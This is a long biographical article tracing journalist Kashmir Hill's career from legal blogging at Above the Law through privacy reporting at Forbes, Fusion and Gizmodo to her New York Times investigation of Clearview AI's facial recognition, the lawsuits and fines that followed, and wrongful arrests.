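# Kashmir Hill: a career from legal blogging to The New York Times

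## Education and legal blogging, 1999 to 2010

Kashmir Hill is an American journalist who covers technology for The New York Times. PEN America's profile page, *Kashmir Hill*, lists her current job as features writer, with a focus on privacy and technology. Her specialty, known as the privacy beat, is reporting on how companies, governments and private individuals collect, combine, sell and use information about people. Her book *Your Face Belongs to Us* is about facial recognition software, which turns a face in a photograph into numbers and looks for the closest match among stored faces.

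Hill had no training in technology or law, although she spent her first years as a writer covering lawyers. She settled on privacy as a subject in February 2009, when a journalism course required her to start a blog. By then she had worked for a law firm, a nonprofit and several newsrooms.

### From Duke to New York University

Hill attended Duke University in Durham, North Carolina, from 1999 to 2003, with a semester in Florence in the autumn of 2001. In May 2003 she moved to Washington to work as a paralegal at Covington & Burling, a large corporate law firm. She described that summer in a 2010 farewell post on Above the Law, the legal blog where she made her name. Dozens of her inquiries about rooms on Craigslist failed until she began mentioning the firm, and she ended up sharing an apartment with four law students who had summer jobs at big firms. Her time at Covington convinced her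 not to apply to law school, even though she had done very well on the entrance exam.

From 2005 to 2008 Hill was a projects manager at the National Press Foundation, a Washington nonprofit that runs educational programmes for journalists. According to the CV she later posted as a student, she organised programmes in Kenya, Canada, China and Australia. She also managed the foundation's annual awards dinner, a black-tie event for a thousand people that raised $600,000. Her first reporting job was an externship (a short work placement) in autumn 2007 at The Washington Examiner, then a local paper, where she covered crime, transportation and city council hearings.

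In June 2008, Hill wrote that she had "caught the journalism bug" in the first post of a personal blog about changing careers (Hill, 2008). She was already writing for Above the Law, and on 2 July she left for Hong Kong to intern for the summer at the International Herald Tribune, the New York Times Company's English-language paper for readers abroad.

The internship coincided with the Beijing Olympics, which Hill covered from a desk in Hong Kong on shifts that ended at one in the morning. She managed web pages, edited photographs and compiled the printed "Scoreboard" of results from wire service reports. When the Associated Press once wrongly credited France with a gold medal, a reader in Paris complained, which relieved Hill because it showed that someone read the Scoreboard, and the paper ran a correction.

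She started a master's degree in magazine journalism at New York University that autumn, in a group of just over twenty students. Fellowship money covered part of the cost. In a blog post that August, Hill (2008) wrote that one of her reasons for going was a fear of "getting sucked into the trade journalism world and never escaping". During her first term she was an editorial intern at The Week, a news magazine, where she checked facts, did research and wrote short items for the travel and consumer pages. Her CV lists December 2009 as her expected graduation date.

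At NYU, Hill took a class in press ethics taught by the journalist David Margolick, who brought in well-known reporters to talk about stories that had gone badly. One of them was John McCandlish Phillips, who in 1965 had revealed in The New York Times that a Ku Klux Klan leader came from a Jewish family. The man killed himself the day the article appeared. Phillips told the students that he did stories as editors assigned them and was "not a deep thinker", as Hill (2008) reported on her blog. Her post drew no moral about privacy, but the case bears on her later work as a stark example of the harm a true story can do to the person it is about.

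Another of her teachers was Ted Conover, who is known for immersion reporting, in which writers live through what they describe. His guide to the method, *Immersion*, appears in the show notes for Hill's 2023 interview on Longform, a podcast about non-fiction writing. The notes list it three minutes before one of Hill's own first-person experiments, stories in which she uses a technology on herself, or gives it up, and records what happens. Conover practised a version of this form, but that is not enough to conclude that Hill got it from him.

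### The Duke degree

Published accounts of Hill's first degree differ. Her student CV lists a B.A. in Italian and European Studies, magna cum laude, with a minor in political science. Several institutions that have hosted her as a speaker describe it as a journalism degree. The Computer History Museum's speaker page, *Kashmir Hill*, credits her with "journalism degrees from Duke University and New York University", and the University of Mississippi (2025) made the same claim.

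The CV is almost certainly right. Hill posted it on an NYU site where employers could search for talent, and someone looking for work in journalism would be unlikely to omit a journalism degree and list Italian instead. She had also said publicly in August 2008, while listing her lack of qualifications to run a legal blog: "She majored in Italian and European Studies. Seriously."

The error probably comes from an ambiguous sentence on PBS's author page, *All posts by Kashmir Hill*, which says that she has degrees from Duke and New York University, "where she studied journalism". The sentence is true if "where" refers only to New York University, but it can also be read to mean that Hill has two journalism degrees. The rest of the museum's text is nearly the same as the PBS text, with the same list of former employers and the same phrase about the "unexpected and sometimes ominous ways" technology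 changes lives, which also appears on the Mississippi page. It looks as if people were shortening a common biography and made the ambiguous statement false when they tidied up its last sentence. This kind of mistake is fairly innocent, unlike the inventions in a machine-written book that was later on sale as Hill's biography.

### Above the Law

David Lat founded Above the Law in August 2006. He had studied at Harvard and Yale Law School, clerked for a federal appeals judge, and worked at the New York firm Wachtell Lipton Rosen & Katz before becoming a federal prosecutor in New Jersey. In 2004, while still a prosecutor, he anonymously started Underneath Their Robes, a gossip blog about federal judges (LawNext, 2017). He gave up his anonymity a year later in an interview with The New Yorker.

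Above the Law covered law firms and law schools in roughly the way the earlier blog had covered judges. In a profile of Lat, Yale Daily News repeated the site's own label, "legal tabloid". A good part of the site's output was news, though. It often broke stories about office indiscretions and layoffs at big firms, according to *Above the Law Founder Moving on to More Oversight Responsibilities* in ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine.

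Hill met Lat at one of the many media awards dinners she attended for her job at the National Press Foundation. Her first post, *Kash In On ATL*, presented her as his "co-blogger for the day". In it she told readers that she was a low-paid nonprofit employee whose legal experience consisted of a spell as a paralegal and a social life full of lawyers, and she asked them to send her tips. According to her farewell post, she began writing for the site in March 2008, which fits her remark in the first post that she had lived in Washington for five years.

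The one-day stint turned into a job. By August 2008 she was an associate editor, writing daily posts on legal news, law firms and what she called "colorful personalities in the law". She wrote as "Kash" and used the royal "we". That month Lat ran "ATL Idol", a contest he and Hill had thought up on a run, to choose a new editor-in-chief. Some readers wrote in Hill's name. She responded with ten reasons why she would be a bad choice, the first being that she was not a lawyer and could not do detailed legal analysis. She also wondered how many posts with a lewd word in the title she could publish before nobody would take her seriously as a journalist. The winner was Elie Mystal, a Harvard Law graduate, whom Firsthand's *Idol gossip* (2008) introduced the next day.

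In the introduction to an interview about Hill's book, Lat later described Mystal as his first full-time hire and Hill as his second (Lat, in *Your Face Belongs To Us*). She must have gone full-time partway through her two and a half years at Above the Law, because she spent the summer of 2008 in Hong Kong, took classes from that September, and split the summer of 2009 between the site and True/Slant, which hosted individual writers' blogs.

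The site had a large audience for a trade publication. Around the end of 2009, Lat told the ABA Journal that it had 8 to 10 million page views a month from roughly 600,000 unique visitors, which are the publisher's own figures (*Above the Law Gets New Management; Readers Wonder about Lat, Mystal*). He said in the same interview that he, Mystal and Hill were "working all the time".

### Reputation and personal data

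Hill wrote mostly about the legal business for the site. In the spring of 2009, while looking for privacy stories for her NYU course, she also published several posts that resembled her later work.

In March, Hill (2009), in *Above The Law article review*, discussed "Slimed Online", a magazine article by Margolick, her ethics teacher from the previous autumn. The article was about a lawsuit over comments on AutoAdmit, a gossip forum for law students. Two women at Yale Law School had sued in 2007 over anonymous comments about them that they said were defamatory and threatening. The comments appeared in Google searches for their names, and the women said this had seriously damaged their chances of getting jobs. To make progress with the case, they had to identify the people using pseudonyms such as "AK47".

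The post was commentary on somebody else's reporting, so it shows her interests more than her skill. But she returned to the same problem at the Times. An insult on an obscure forum does limited damage if only the regulars see it, but once a search engine links it to the victim's name, every future employer is likely to see it too. The victim also may not know whom to sue. Above the Law was an odd place to make this point, because it had its own rowdy anonymous commenters.

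The second story was a scoop that began with a remark by Antonin Scalia, a US Supreme Court justice. At a conference in January 2009, Scalia had dismissed the idea that every fact about a person's life deserves protection: "Every single datum about my life is private? That's silly." He made an exception for medical records and drug prescriptions, but argued that addresses had always been available to the public, even if technology had made them easier to find.

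Joel Reidenberg, who taught information privacy law at Fordham University in New York, had his students compile a dossier on someone each year from material freely available online. According to Fordham, the target was usually Reidenberg himself, but this time he chose Scalia. Over the semester, the students compiled a 15-page dossier containing the justice's home address and phone number, the value of his house, his tastes in food and films, his wife's personal email address and photographs of his grandchildren.

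Reidenberg mentioned the exercise in a talk at a privacy conference at Fordham on 21 April. Hill was in the audience and wrote about the exercise for Above the Law in "What Fordham Knows About Justice Scalia". She then phoned the Supreme Court to ask Scalia for comment, and he sent one through the court's public information officer. Hill was delighted and wrote on her personal blog that an exclusive quote from a justice was "definitely a first for me" (Hill, 2009).

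Scalia was angry, but he did not change his mind about the law. He called the exercise an example of "perfectly legal, abominably poor judgment", and a court spokeswoman confirmed the statement to the ABA Journal. He also compared it with free speech: "What can be said often should not be said." Hill's course blog, The Not-So Private Parts (2009), also quoted that comparison.

Reidenberg replied that he had never published the dossier and had wanted to teach his class about aggregation (putting scattered facts together) and secondary use (using information for a purpose other than the one it was given for). The students were "pretty shocked" by what they had assembled, he wrote in a response that TeachPrivacy published. He and Scalia were partly addressing different questions. Scalia's claim was about what the law forbids, and a collection of legally obtained facts doesn't refute it. Reidenberg's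 point was that the collection is more invasive than any single fact in it, and Scalia's annoyance gave some support to that. Neither could settle whether the law should treat the collection differently from its parts.

That question recurs in much reporting on privacy. Data brokers sell personal data that they gather from many sources, much as the Fordham students gathered it for course credit. Reidenberg had announced the exercise at a conference, where anyone present could have reported it, but Hill was the one who recognized it as a story and called the person it was about. Other outlets followed, including The New York Times. Benton's *Law Students Teach Scalia About Privacy and the Web* summarizes the Times article.

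In June she retold the story for a general audience in Washingtonian, a city magazine (Hill 2009, *Targeting Scalia's Secrets*). She and Lat then wrote the magazine's December 2009 cover story, "Why Lawyers Make So Much Money". A notice on Above the Law credits them with that article and Marisa Kashino, a staff writer at the magazine, with the list of 30 top lawyers and a piece on how to make partner. Washingtonian advertised the package on its contents page by asking whether readers would pay $1,000 an hour for a lawyer (Washingtonian 2009, *December 2009 Contents*).

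Privacy was harder to define than lawyers' pay. At the Fordham conference, the law professor Daniel Solove, whose books were on Hill's reading list at NYU, had called it "a concept in disarray", with so many meanings that it no longer had a legal one. Hill agreed, writing that vagueness had been the most difficult part of making privacy the theme of her year's work because the subject "extends into everything". Unlike a court, which needs a definition before it can decide a case, a reporter can write about a particular person and a particular piece of information, as Hill did in her two best posts that spring.

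She left her daily job at Above the Law in August 2010, though she planned to keep writing a weekly column there. Forbes had hired her to write about privacy, law, social media and technology, and she took The Not-So Private Parts with her. In her farewell post, she thanked the site's readers for putting up with someone who was not a lawyer but "just a little journalist".

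## Privacy reporting at Forbes, Fusion and Gizmodo Media, 2010 to 2019

The Not-So Private Parts began as a course blog on a free Blogspot page. On 2 May 2009 Hill posted a notice on the blog that sent readers to True/Slant, which Forbes bought in 2010. The blog was a year and a half old when she took it to Forbes, its third host.

Hill's early plans for the blog were mostly questions. On her student portfolio page, she asked which parts of their privacy people give up willingly, and whether Americans still worried more about government than about corporations, as conventional wisdom held. When other writers cited Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, to declare the age of privacy over, Hill pointed out on True/Slant that he had said only that social norms were changing; the claim that privacy was over came from a technology blogger.

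Hill wrote for Forbes for four years. *The Not-So Private Parts (defunct)*, an ABA Journal directory entry, describes her blog there as covering the growing number of ways to search for or track people, and whether to protect privacy or "get used to being more exposed". Much of her work was quick commentary on other people's reporting, but she also began to try out technology herself. In 2013 she spent a week in San Francisco paying for everything in bitcoin. The same year she found that some owners of a home-automation system had left its controls open on the web without a password. She phoned one of them, a stranger in Oregon, and switched his bedroom lights on and off from her computer.

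### The Target pregnancy story

Hill's best-known Forbes post, one of her quick ones, appeared in February 2012 under the headline "How Target Figured Out A Teen Girl Was Pregnant Before Her Father Did". Its substance came from a New York Times article by Charles Duhigg, "How Companies Learn Your Secrets", and Hill credited him. A psychology blog's copy of the post, *Target's Pregnancy Prediction Formula* (2014), opens with Duhigg's name and explains that he had interviewed Andrew Pole, a statistician at the American retailer Target, before the company "freaked out and cut off all communications".

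Target gave each customer a Guest ID, tied to a credit card, name or email address. It stored everything the customer had bought under that ID, along with demographic information it had collected or bought from others. The company also ran a baby registry, so Pole could study what registered women bought at each stage of pregnancy and then look for the same pattern among customers who hadn't registered.

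Donenfeld (2012), in *Statistics*, reposted the Times passages that describe the signals. Women on the registry bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester. Sometime in the first 20 weeks, they stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc. Suddenly buying a lot of scent-free soap and very large bags of cotton balls, along with hand sanitizer and washcloths, suggested that the birth was close. Many people buy lotion, so a single purchase meant little. Pole combined about 25 products into a score, which let Target time its coupons.

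The anecdote in the headline took up a small part of Duhigg's article. A man complained at a Target store near Minneapolis that his high-school-aged daughter was getting coupons for cribs and baby clothes. The manager apologised. When the two men spoke again, the father apologised because he had since learned that his daughter was pregnant.

Piatetsky (2014), in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?*, attributed the post's success largely to its headline. Duhigg's title was less dramatic, and Pole had presented the work at an industry conference in 2010. Hill's version featured a family secret that the company knew first. As other outlets picked up the story, some details changed. The headline of Time's *How Target Knew a High School Girl Was Pregnant* replaced the father with both parents. A post on a Harvard site, *Target Using Predictive Analytics to Increase Value Capture*, said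 the girl was 16, an age Duhigg had not given. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 170* placed the family in Atlanta, probably through confusion with a hypothetical shopper elsewhere in Duhigg's article.

Critics doubt, with good reason, that the anecdote shows accurate prediction. The father is anonymous, and his story reached Duhigg through a Target employee. Nothing in the story establishes that the coupons came from Pole's model, and they could have been part of an ordinary mailing or a response to something the daughter had bought or signed up for. The AI Incident Database files Hill's post and Duhigg's article alongside a rebuttal titled "Target didn't figure out a teen girl was pregnant before her father did".

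Even if the model did choose the coupons, one correct guess is little evidence of its accuracy. In an invented example, 30,000 of the million women who shop at a store are pregnant. A model correctly flags 80 percent of them, or 24,000, and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 970,000, or 48,500. Two out of three women who get the coupons are then not pregnant. They throw the coupons away and nobody writes about them, while any of the 24,000 correct guesses could lead to a story about an angry father. Such a model would still be useful to Target, since a third of the women it flags are pregnant, compared with 3 percent of all the women who shop there, but flagging a particular girl would be far from "figuring out" that she was pregnant.

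Hill's headline therefore claimed more than anyone had shown, the sort of exaggeration she had objected to in the Zuckerberg case. The privacy concern is still valid, though, because Target was trying to infer pregnancies from women's purchases, and a woman might object to that whether or not the guess was right.

### Fusion and the Kansas farm

In 2014 Hill moved to Fusion, a television channel and website aimed at young adults, where she edited the technology section, Real Future. Fusion's owner, the broadcaster Univision, bought most of Gawker Media's websites in 2016 and renamed them Gizmodo Media Group. Fusion's website joined that group and became Splinter in 2017. Hill moved to the group's investigative team, the Special Projects Desk.

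At Fusion she had more room for stories that took weeks. In 2015 she made up a karaoke truck business, the Freakin' Awesome Karaoke Express, and bought it glowing reviews and social media followers to show how cheaply a fake business could gain a reputation.

Hill's most consequential Fusion story began with a young couple in Atlanta. Dozens of strangers had come to their house looking for lost and stolen phones that tracking apps wrongly placed there. She investigated with the podcast Reply All and a security researcher, Dave Maynor, who found that the house was one of the few in its neighbourhood with Wi-Fi. Some location programs look for a permanent network to use as a reference point, and they repeatedly used the couple's.

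Hill wondered whether other homes had similar trouble. She described the search for them in an April 2016 article, which The Week printed in shortened form as *How an internet mapping glitch turned this Kansas farm into digital hell*. Maynor wrote a program to count how many internet connections were assigned to each location in a public database from MaxMind, a Massachusetts company that estimates where connections are. Within days he had a spreadsheet of thousands of homes. The Atlanta house ranked 865th. A farm outside Potwin, Kansas, that belonged to 82-year-old Joyce Taylor ranked first, with roughly ten times as many connections as any other location.

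The mistake went back to 2002. Every device on the internet uses an IP address, a number that tells other computers where to send data. The number does not include a physical location, so MaxMind has to infer one. It can record the addresses of Wi-Fi networks from a passing car, collect GPS readings from phone apps, or assume that an address is at the office of the company that owns it. These methods sometimes narrow the location to a house and sometimes only to a country. When MaxMind could tell only that an address was in the United States, it entered a default point near the middle of the country.

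The geographic centre of the contiguous United States is at about 39.8333333, −98.585522. MaxMind chose simpler coordinates, 38.0000, −97.0000, which are two hours' drive away and happened to be in Taylor's front yard.

Suppose that a swindler somewhere in America then sends a fraudulent email, and the victim enters the IP address into a lookup tool that relies on MaxMind. If the company knows only that the address is American, the tool returns the default coordinates, and a map shows a farmhouse there, even though the coordinates stand for the whole country. Police also mistook the farm for suspects' actual location after getting their IP addresses from companies such as Google and Facebook. About 5,000 companies used MaxMind's data, which placed more than 600 million IP addresses at the farm. Hill's later account of a visit there, Splinter's *Visit the Kansas farm that accidentally became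 the digital center*, gives the figure as 660 million "devices", but devices are not the same as addresses, since a household's phones and computers usually share one address.

FBI agents, federal marshals and tax collectors came to the farm, along with ambulance crews looking for suicidal veterans and police officers looking for runaway children. Strangers searched the barn, and someone left a broken toilet in the driveway. The county sheriff put up a sign telling people to stay away and call him instead. Hill wrote that this had gone on for a decade, though Taylor said the first angry call came in 2011. Neither Taylor nor her tenants knew the cause until Hill phoned.

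MaxMind's co-founder Thomas Mather told Hill that the company had always advertised its data as accurate to a city or ZIP code, and that "it didn't occur to us" that people would use it to find households. He also said that MaxMind had been unaware of the problem until Hill got in touch. A network engineer replied "Bull!" on the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group, NANOG (2016), and claimed he could dig up dozens of emails in which colleagues and customers had complained to MaxMind about its default answers. Both men could be right, since people could have complained that the database gave silly answers without telling MaxMind that armed officers were visiting an old woman's property because of them. But if the engineer's account is accurate, MaxMind had years of warning that customers were misreading the default.

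The company moved its default locations into bodies of water and refreshed its database the week after Mather's reply. The American default went to the middle of a Kansas lake. This did not fix the copies customers already had, and some customers updated only every few months. That August, the tenants' lawyer said the sheriff's office had been to the farm about a month earlier, according to Ars Technica's *Kansas couple sues IP mapping firm* (2016).

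The tenants, James and Theresa Arnold, had just sued MaxMind in federal court. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that they wanted more than $75,000, but that is the minimum for most federal suits between residents of different states, so it is a poor guide to what they hoped to get. The parties settled in September 2017. Besides Taylor's farm, there were default points on homeowners' land in other parts of the country, according to a summary of Hill's reporting in the library of the journalists' association Investigative Reporters and Editors, IRE (2025).

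The story earned an honorable mention from the Society of American Business Editors and Writers (SABEW) in the technology category for medium-sized newsrooms. SABEW's *2016 Best in Business Honorees* lists it behind the winner, a Forbes.com series on gun sales. In *2016 Best in Business Honorees with Judges’ Comments*, the judges called it "a delightful tech mystery that she helped track down and fix". There is no good evidence that the National Press Club also honored it. The club is easy to confuse with the National Press Foundation, which gave Hill a different award two years later.

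### The House That Spied on Me

Anyone could inspect the database behind the Kansas story, but much of what companies know about people is harder to see from outside. At Gizmodo Media, Hill spent a good deal of time investigating this less visible data. She found that Facebook's "People You May Know" feature had suggested a psychiatrist's patients to one another as friends and that it drew on address books uploaded by other users.

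Hill also did some of her reporting as a customer. In December 2017 she filled her one-bedroom apartment in San Francisco with internet-connected devices, including an Amazon Echo speaker, lights, a coffee maker, a security camera, a toothbrush and a bed sensor. Her colleague Surya Mattu, an engineer and journalist, monitored the data they sent out. In their April 2018 talk at the TED conference, *What your smart devices know (and share) about you*, Hill and Mattu (2018) said there were 18 devices.

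Hill and Mattu wrote alternating passages of Gizmodo's *The House That Spied on Me*, published in February 2018. Mattu turned a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, into a Wi-Fi router, and Hill connected all her devices to it. He could then record each time a device contacted a server outside the home. This gave him the same view as Hill's internet provider, Comcast. They chose that view because Congress had voted in 2017 to let providers sell customers' usage data.

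Most of the traffic was encrypted, and Mattu decided not to break the encryption because he wanted to study the devices as sold. For encrypted traffic, he saw only metadata, which showed when a device sent something, how much it sent, and to which server. He compared this to seeing an envelope without being able to read the letter.

Two months of network metadata showed Mattu when the family woke up, because the Echo usually began streaming from Spotify between six and eight in the morning. An app that plays soothing sounds ran between six and eight in the evening, when Hill put her one-year-old daughter to bed. Hill's toothbrush produced a recognisable burst of data whenever she used it. The devices generated traffic every hour of the two months, even when the apartment was empty. The Echo contacted Amazon every couple of minutes, including when its microphone was off, and on one day in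 January the coffee maker tried to reach its server more than 2,000 times because the server was down.

The television revealed the most about the family. The streaming service Hulu did not encrypt its traffic, so Mattu could read the titles of the episodes they watched. The television also sent this information to two audience-tracking services, one owned by the ratings company Nielsen. Netflix encrypted its video but not the pictures advertising other shows, so Mattu could see what it recommended to the family. The experiment also prompted Hill to read the privacy policy of Vizio, which made the television. In 2017, Vizio had paid $2.2 million to settle a case over second-by-second tracking of what people watched, which it had switched on by default in 11 million televisions.

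A first-person experiment like this has an advantage over a survey of privacy policies. Hill knew what had happened in the apartment and Mattu knew what the router had recorded, so they could compare the two. When he saw that the television had been on all through Christmas Day and didn't know why, she could tell him it was showing basketball. She could also expose her own life in detail without persuading a stranger to expose theirs, although her husband was less keen and unplugged the camera while she was in Spain.

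The experiment covered only one household, with devices that Hill had chosen, and everyone in it knew about the monitoring, even if they sometimes forgot. Mattu could also draw inferences more easily than Comcast could. Rain sounds at seven in the evening, for example, suggest a child's bedtime much more strongly to someone who already knows that a child lives there. The router did not monitor the port that the bed sensor used, so Mattu learned nothing about the bedroom.

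Hill concluded that the main reason to avoid a smart home is that it is "annoying as hell". She needed 14 apps to run hers, and the coffee maker often didn't respond to her. In a radio interview, NPR's *What happens when you fill a house with smart technology* (2018), she said everyone could use something like Mattu's router, because people share custody of these products with the companies that made them and should be able to see what the products send.

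The National Press Foundation, where Hill had worked before she became a reporter, gave Hill and Mattu its 2018 Technology in Journalism Award. In the announcement, *Gizmodo Journalists Win Tech in Journalism Award*, the judges wrote that the router could monitor "all the information" the devices sent to their manufacturers. That overstates what the router could do, because Mattu could not read much of that information.

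### Six weeks without the tech giants

Dhruv Mehrotra, who had helped analyse the smart home's data, built the equipment for Hill's next big experiment. For a series Gizmodo published in January and February 2019, she tried to live without Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Apple. She gave up one company a week for five weeks and all five in the sixth.

Mehrotra set up a virtual private network, which sends all of a device's internet traffic through one intermediary server. He looked up the IP addresses that each company controlled and programmed the server to refuse any traffic to or from them. An IP address is a fairly good guide to which company owns a server. This method cut Hill off from the companies' own products and from anyone else's products that ran on the companies' servers.

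When Hill blocked Amazon, she also lost Netflix and many sites with no obvious link to the company, because Amazon rents out computing power to other businesses. Something she ordered on eBay still arrived in an Amazon package because the seller used Amazon's warehouses. When she blocked Google, she lost Uber and Lyft, which relied on its maps, and Spotify, which stored its music on Google's servers. She could not log in to Dropbox, which used a Google test to check that she was human. Many other pages loaded slowly while they waited for Google's fonts or tracking code.

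In the remaining weeks, Hill missed news from friends when she left Facebook, and she had to replace her phone and laptop because Apple made both. She ended up with a basic Nokia phone. Microsoft was the easiest to give up, as far as she could tell. The blocking was incomplete because many companies deliver their material through intermediaries such as Akamai, whose addresses Mehrotra could not block without cutting off many unrelated sites.

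The series is good evidence that people who dislike these companies cannot simply stop using them, despite the common argument that they can. Hill had technical help, was paid by her employer to try, and only had to last a week at a time. She still could not avoid the companies completely, in part because customers of a service like Spotify have no say in whose servers it uses.

Hill's experiment is much weaker evidence about market power, which in economics means roughly a company's ability to raise prices or offer worse terms without losing much business. Measuring that requires knowing what alternatives the company's customers have and how difficult or expensive it would be to switch. Netflix broke when Mehrotra blocked Amazon because Netflix had chosen Amazon as a supplier, and it might have been able to choose another. A sudden block also exaggerates dependence. If Amazon's cloud business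 raised its prices sharply, its customers would have months to move, whereas Hill's apps lost access immediately. Blocking Akamai would also have broken much of the web, and few people would conclude from that alone that Akamai was a monopoly.

Hill's week without Facebook is more relevant to the economic question, even though less of the internet stopped working. She could easily have joined another social network, but her friends would not have been on it. That is a barrier to competitors, though her experience alone isn't enough to measure how large it is. Hill left for The New York Times later that year.

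## The New York Times: facial recognition, a book and connected cars, 2019 to 2024

The Times hired Hill in 2019 as an enterprise reporter on its business desk, to develop long stories of her own instead of following the day's news. In the announcement, published by Talking Biz News, the business editor Ellen Pollock quoted Hill's description of her beat as "the looming tech dystopia and how we can try to avoid ...". Hill was already known for first-person experiments such as the smart home. Her best-known investigation for the paper began more conventionally, with a public records request, but the company she was investigating soon started watching her.

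### Finding Clearview AI

In autumn 2019 Hill received a tip from Freddy Martinez, whom the New Statesman identifies as an analyst at Open the Government, a non-profit that campaigns for transparency. Martinez had been finding out which facial recognition products police forces used and what they paid. The Atlanta police had released a 26-page file that mentioned Clearview AI, a company he didn't know. Clearview claimed to have automatically copied billions of photographs from websites and to be selling searches of them to hundreds of police agencies.

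The file also contained a confidential legal memo by Paul Clement, a former solicitor general under George W. Bush, assuring police that they could legally use the product. Hill recalled in a 2023 Fresh Air radio interview, *Exposing the secretive company at the forefront of facial recognition technology*, that she noticed the memo immediately.

Clearview's website did not mention faces. It listed an office address a few blocks from the Times, but when Hill walked over, she found no such building. The only employee on LinkedIn was a "John Good" with two connections, who never replied to her. The other people she phoned did not call back, so she went looking for police officers who had used the app.

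One of them, a detective in Gainesville, Florida, had a stack of unsolved fraud cases with photographs from cash machines and bank counters. Florida's facial recognition system had found no matches. During a free trial, Clearview gave him one match after another, Hill said in a talk at the University of Virginia School of Law, which the school published. He offered to run her photograph through Clearview, then stopped answering her messages. The same thing happened with other officers.

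Hill eventually learned that Clearview had set an alert for her face. Whenever an officer uploaded her picture, the company phoned and told the officer not to talk to her. For a while it also blocked all results for her. Police who relied on Clearview were therefore showing a private company whom they were looking for, and trusting it not to hide anyone.

Clearview later hired a crisis communications consultant, and Hill met Hoan Ton-That, its technical co-founder. He had grown up in Australia and left college at 19 for San Francisco, where he made Facebook apps and iPhone quizzes. He also made an app called Trump Hair. His business partner, Richard Schwartz, had been an aide to Rudolph Giuliani when Giuliani was mayor of New York.

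### How the search worked, and who used it

The Times published Hill's article about Clearview's product on 18 January 2020. Clearview's programs copied photographs from millions of websites, including Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and YouTube, and kept the address of the page where each one appeared. Its software then calculated a set of numbers for each face, called a facial vector, that should be similar for two photographs of the same person.

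When an officer uploaded a picture of a stranger, the software displayed the photographs with the closest vectors, along with their links. The face match only connected one picture to another, and the name came from the links, which often revealed much else, including the person's friends, politics and religion, as Hamilton (2026) explained in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, an opinion for a federal appeals court. Matching let police search scraped faces that would otherwise have been mostly unsorted, and scraping extended the search beyond the mug shots and driving licence photographs they already had.

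The database held more than 3 billion photographs at the time, and at least 600 law enforcement agencies had used it, according to Biometric Update's *The promise and hazard of facial biometrics*, a trade report on Hill's findings. It held about ten billion by October 2021, and in September 2024 the company claimed more than 50 billion on its website. These are counts of images, so one person can appear many times. A search for Hill brought up about 160 photographs, including one from Washington that showed her walking past in the background. She recognised herself in it by a coat she had bought in Tokyo.

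People outside the police also used Clearview's app in its early days. The company pitched it to shops, hotels and property owners, and gave it to possible investors. John Catsimatidis, who owns a chain of New York grocery stores, told Hill that he had a waiter photograph his daughter and her date in a restaurant so he could identify the man. BuzzFeed News later found that police officers had sometimes used Clearview without training or oversight, and often without their superiors' knowledge.

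Investigators also used the app to solve serious crimes. A Department of Homeland Security officer told Hill about an image of child sexual abuse found in an account in Syria. Electrical outlets in the picture suggested it was taken in the United States. Clearview matched the abuser to a man in the background of an Instagram photograph, standing behind a counter at a bodybuilding convention in Las Vegas. The officer phoned the company that ran the counter, which led to the man's arrest.

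Hill's January 2020 article about Clearview, *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It*, raised the risk of mistaken matches but reported no false arrests. Much of its force came from officers who said that the app worked extremely well, and it also gave Ton-That's view that police work was the best use of the technology. Hill's first story about a wrongful arrest appeared that June and concerned other companies' software. Some online summaries wrongly say that in the January article she described Clearview's technology as flawed and blamed it for false arrests, probably because they merge several years of her reporting into one article.

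### Lawsuits and fines

The first federal lawsuit came four days after the article. The article "sparked a flurry" of class actions, the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois wrote in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*. Several technology companies sent letters demanding that Clearview stop scraping their sites and delete what it had taken. By the time of Hill's 2023 radio interview, none of them had sued, and as far as she knew, Clearview had deleted nothing.

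The strongest claims came from Illinois, where a 2008 law forbids private companies to collect people's biometric information, such as face measurements, without written consent. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under that law. Clearview argued that the law violated its right to free speech because gathering and distributing information is a form of speech. A state court refused to dismiss the case on that ground, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Clearview and ACLU Reach Settlement to Limit Access to Photo Database* (2022). In the May 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop giving most private businesses and individuals access to its database nationwide, but it could keep selling to federal agencies and to police outside Illinois.

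The class actions have gone less well for the people in the photographs. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the two sides agreed in 2023 that the class would get the value of a 23 percent stake in the company, which the district court valued at $51.75 million. Clearview admitted no liability. The judge approved the deal in March 2025, but the appeals court threw it out on 13 July 2026.

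The court objected to how the deal divided the money. Each claimant from Illinois would have received ten shares of the fund, each claimant from California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. Hamilton pointed out that nobody who belonged only to the last group had represented it in the negotiations. The court accepted in principle that the deal paid claimants in equity and placed no new limits on Clearview's business.

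European regulators were stricter with Clearview. Britain fined it £7.5 million in 2022, and Italy also fined it. France fined it €20 million in 2022 and imposed a further penalty in May 2023, as Fortune's *Facial recognition firm Clearview fined €30.5 million* (2024) reported. Ton-That told the French that EU privacy law did not cover Clearview, which had no offices or customers in France. The Netherlands fined the company €30.5 million in 2024. The Dutch authority found that Clearview had processed biometric data without a legal basis and had ignored two people's requests to see their data, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*.

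The British case raises the same question of jurisdiction. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction over Clearview, and a higher tribunal largely reversed that ruling in October 2025, according to ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview appealed to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case in October 2026. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reported the company's arguments that its technology does not monitor anyone's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. No judgment had appeared by early December.

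The clearest legal result of Hill's article is the American limit on who can search the database, but nothing has yet stopped it from growing.

### Wrongful arrests

Hill wrote about three people who were wrongfully arrested after facial recognition matches. Her June 2020 story was about Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had arrested that January over watches stolen from a shop. In December 2020 she wrote about Nijeer Parks, who had spent ten days in a New Jersey jail in 2019 because police wrongly linked him to a theft at a hotel. In August 2023 she wrote about Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police had arrested for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. All three are Black, and Hill said that autumn that so was everyone else then known to have been wrongfully arrested after a face match.

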